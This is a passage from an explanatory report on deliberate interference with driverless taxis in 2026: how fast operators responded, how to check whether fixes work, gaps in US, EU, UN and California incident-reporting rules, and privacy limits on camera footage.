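| May 2026 | Cars had trouble in construction zones | Waymo suspended all freeway service that month, and recalled cars over closed freeway lanes in November |
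| May 2026 | Two men attacked an occupied car | Two months later, the passenger still did not have the video |
| September to December 2026 | One man in Denver trapped and egged cars about 30 times | No lasting solution by early December |

The quickest responses were withdrawals, because Waymo could stop sending cars to a street or freeway long before it knew how to make them drive there safely. The six months between the freeway suspension and the recall may overstate how long the repair took, since a company can fix part of a problem before announcing a recall.

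In the two cases that most clearly dragged on, the operator could not stop the people involved by itself. An adaptive adversary can look for a new weakness while engineers work on the old one, so a maker should not estimate its reaction time to one from its record on problems that don't adapt, such as floods and construction zones. It should measure how long it takes to stop actual interference, including cases that are still unresolved.

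On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars became stuck in traffic lanes as crowds grew around San Francisco's fireworks. The mayor wrote that they had blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill, and asked the company to prove its cars could cope before deploying them. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. Barmann gives no sign that anyone caused this on purpose, but someone who wanted to block a city centre could learn from the incident that a large crowd and a fleet of cautious cars may be enough.

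### Checking whether people adapt again

After a fix, the operator has to separate two questions: whether the old method still works, and whether people have found another.

Checking whether a fix has reduced events takes a few weeks. At six events a week, four weeks would bring about 24. If the underlying rate had not changed, the probability of seeing 12 or fewer would be below 1 per cent. But an alarm tends to sound after an unusually bad few weeks, and events often fall after such periods even without a fix. Releasing the fix in half the cities first would show whether events fell faster there than in the rest, although it would leave the other half exposed for longer.

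To answer the second question, the operator has to count all the methods together. Suppose cones trap six taxis a week and a fix cuts this to two, but people begin using parked cars, which trap three a week. Cone incidents fall by two thirds, but the total falls only from six to five. New York's falling evasion rate could hide a similar switch.

People may take longer to find a new method than the operator took to test the fix, so the checks should continue for months, with a new baseline for the alarm. If the normal rate has fallen from two a week to 0.5, an alarm set to detect a rise from two to six could miss a fourfold increase to two.

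### What companies must report

Regulators could compare reports from different companies and notice when an exploit moves from one fleet to another, but only if companies report the exploit. Most rules require a report only after a crash, so exploits that don't cause one may go unreported.

| Rules | Fastest report | Later reports | Would a blocked car without a crash appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
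| US Standing General Order | Five days, for serious crashes | Monthly, for lesser crashes with property damage | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Without delay, for collisions with injury, an airbag or damage above a threshold | One month for some problems, and yearly totals | Perhaps |
| UN rules | Prompt notice of critical occurrences | Short-term and periodic reports | Unclear |
| California's older testing rules | Ten days, for collisions | Yearly list of disengagements | Usually not |

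In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025. A company must report a crash involving a driverless car within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is struck, an airbag goes off or a vehicle is towed. The automation must have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Other crashes go into a monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the driverless car was the only vehicle involved, or it struck something.

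A crash under this order requires a physical impact. A cone on the bonnet therefore doesn't count, and apparently neither does a hard stop that injures a passenger, if the car touches nothing. Attacks are less clear, because someone who smashes a window has arguably caused an impact between a vehicle and another road user, with property damage, which is close to the order's definition. But the order is plainly about collisions, so one company might report the attack and another might not.

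NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) shows that the agency kept its reporting rules after receiving 14 comments. It declined to require reports of near misses because they would increase the burden on companies. It estimates the current burden at 19,208 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs across all companies. A monthly total of blockages and forced stops should add little to that, since a careful operator would need the figures anyway.

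NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism for safety defects. This explains much of the gap, because a car that stops for a person in its path has no obvious defect. The agency can still learn about interference from complaints and news reports, and open an investigation. The order lasts three years from April 2025. NHTSA plans to make it a permanent rule, and could extend it to cover interference when it does.

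Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants companies to report whether a car called on remote assistance or brought itself to a safe stop, and how many miles the fleet drove. The proposal would improve crash reports, but it would reveal most interference only if companies also reported these details for events without a crash. In its January 2026 survey, 89 per cent of Americans said companies should have to report collisions or other incidents that jeopardise safety.

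The European rules come closer because their definition of operational safety includes foreseeable misuse by "other road users", so a manufacturer has to consider pedestrians who exploit its cars. But the list of events to report mentions misuse only by the vehicle's own users. It also includes tampering, cybersecurity, remote staff's involvement in major failures, and new scenarios that matter for safety. These headings are examples, so one manufacturer could report a cone incident as a new scenario and another could leave it out.

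The reporting deadlines also give manufacturers an incentive not to act. If a manufacturer changes its cars to deal with a new and unreasonable risk, it must report the scenario within a month; otherwise, it can wait for the yearly report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation but did not change these duties.

Once in force, the UN rules will require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A passenger trapped in a blocked taxi for ten minutes could reasonably count as significant. UNECE's *Status of GID for post-deployment provisions, including ISMR* lists guidance on report templates and safety performance indicators as finished, but examples of reportable situations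 as still in progress. Adding a blocked taxi to those examples would make clear that manufacturers should report it, and would be easier than amending the regulation.

California has long required companies testing driverless cars to report collisions and occasions when the automation disengaged. A car can sit stopped behind a cone with its automation still on, so neither record would necessarily show the stop. The state has been rewriting its rules for testing and deployment. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* describes further revisions after a public hearing, so companies' duties depend on the final wording.

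A company could publish a monthly count of blockages, attacks and forced stops, along with the miles driven, without waiting for any of these rules. It could leave out details that would teach anyone a new method. It might fear looking worse than competitors that publish nothing, so regulators have a good reason to require the same count from everyone.

### Privacy

Most of these countermeasures work better with more video, but a driverless taxi films everyone it passes. Almost none of those people have interfered with the car or agreed to be recorded.

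The strongest case for identifying people is that one man who causes 30 incidents is a different problem from 30 people who cause one each. But automatic face recognition would be a poor way to tell them apart. Suppose a fleet's cameras capture 5 million faces a week, and software wrongly matches one in 100,000 of them to a list of known offenders. That would be 50 false matches a week, compared with perhaps two correct ones. If the fleet's taxis refused to stop near everyone matched, or called the police, they would harm far more innocent people than the number of offenders they caught.

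Staff can often recognise a repeat offender without a face database. The man in Denver keeps using the same Corolla, so recording the vehicle, place and method would link most of his incidents. The operator could keep a short clip of each suspected event long enough to find a pattern, and delete ordinary street footage quickly. It could also blur faces in the clips that engineers use, and let staff see the originals only when investigating an attack.

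Deciding whether to keep images of people who interfere with cars is harder when they are protesting. A group that puts cones on empty cars is also making a political point, and a searchable archive of its members' faces could be used for purposes unrelated to road safety. Companies should not keep such an archive just because it might help with a future prosecution.

At present, people can lose their privacy without gaining much protection. The car carrying the passenger in the Marina District attack would have filmed the whole event, but he could not get the video. A rule that gave victims access to footage of attacks on them, and limited its other uses, would partly correct this imbalance.
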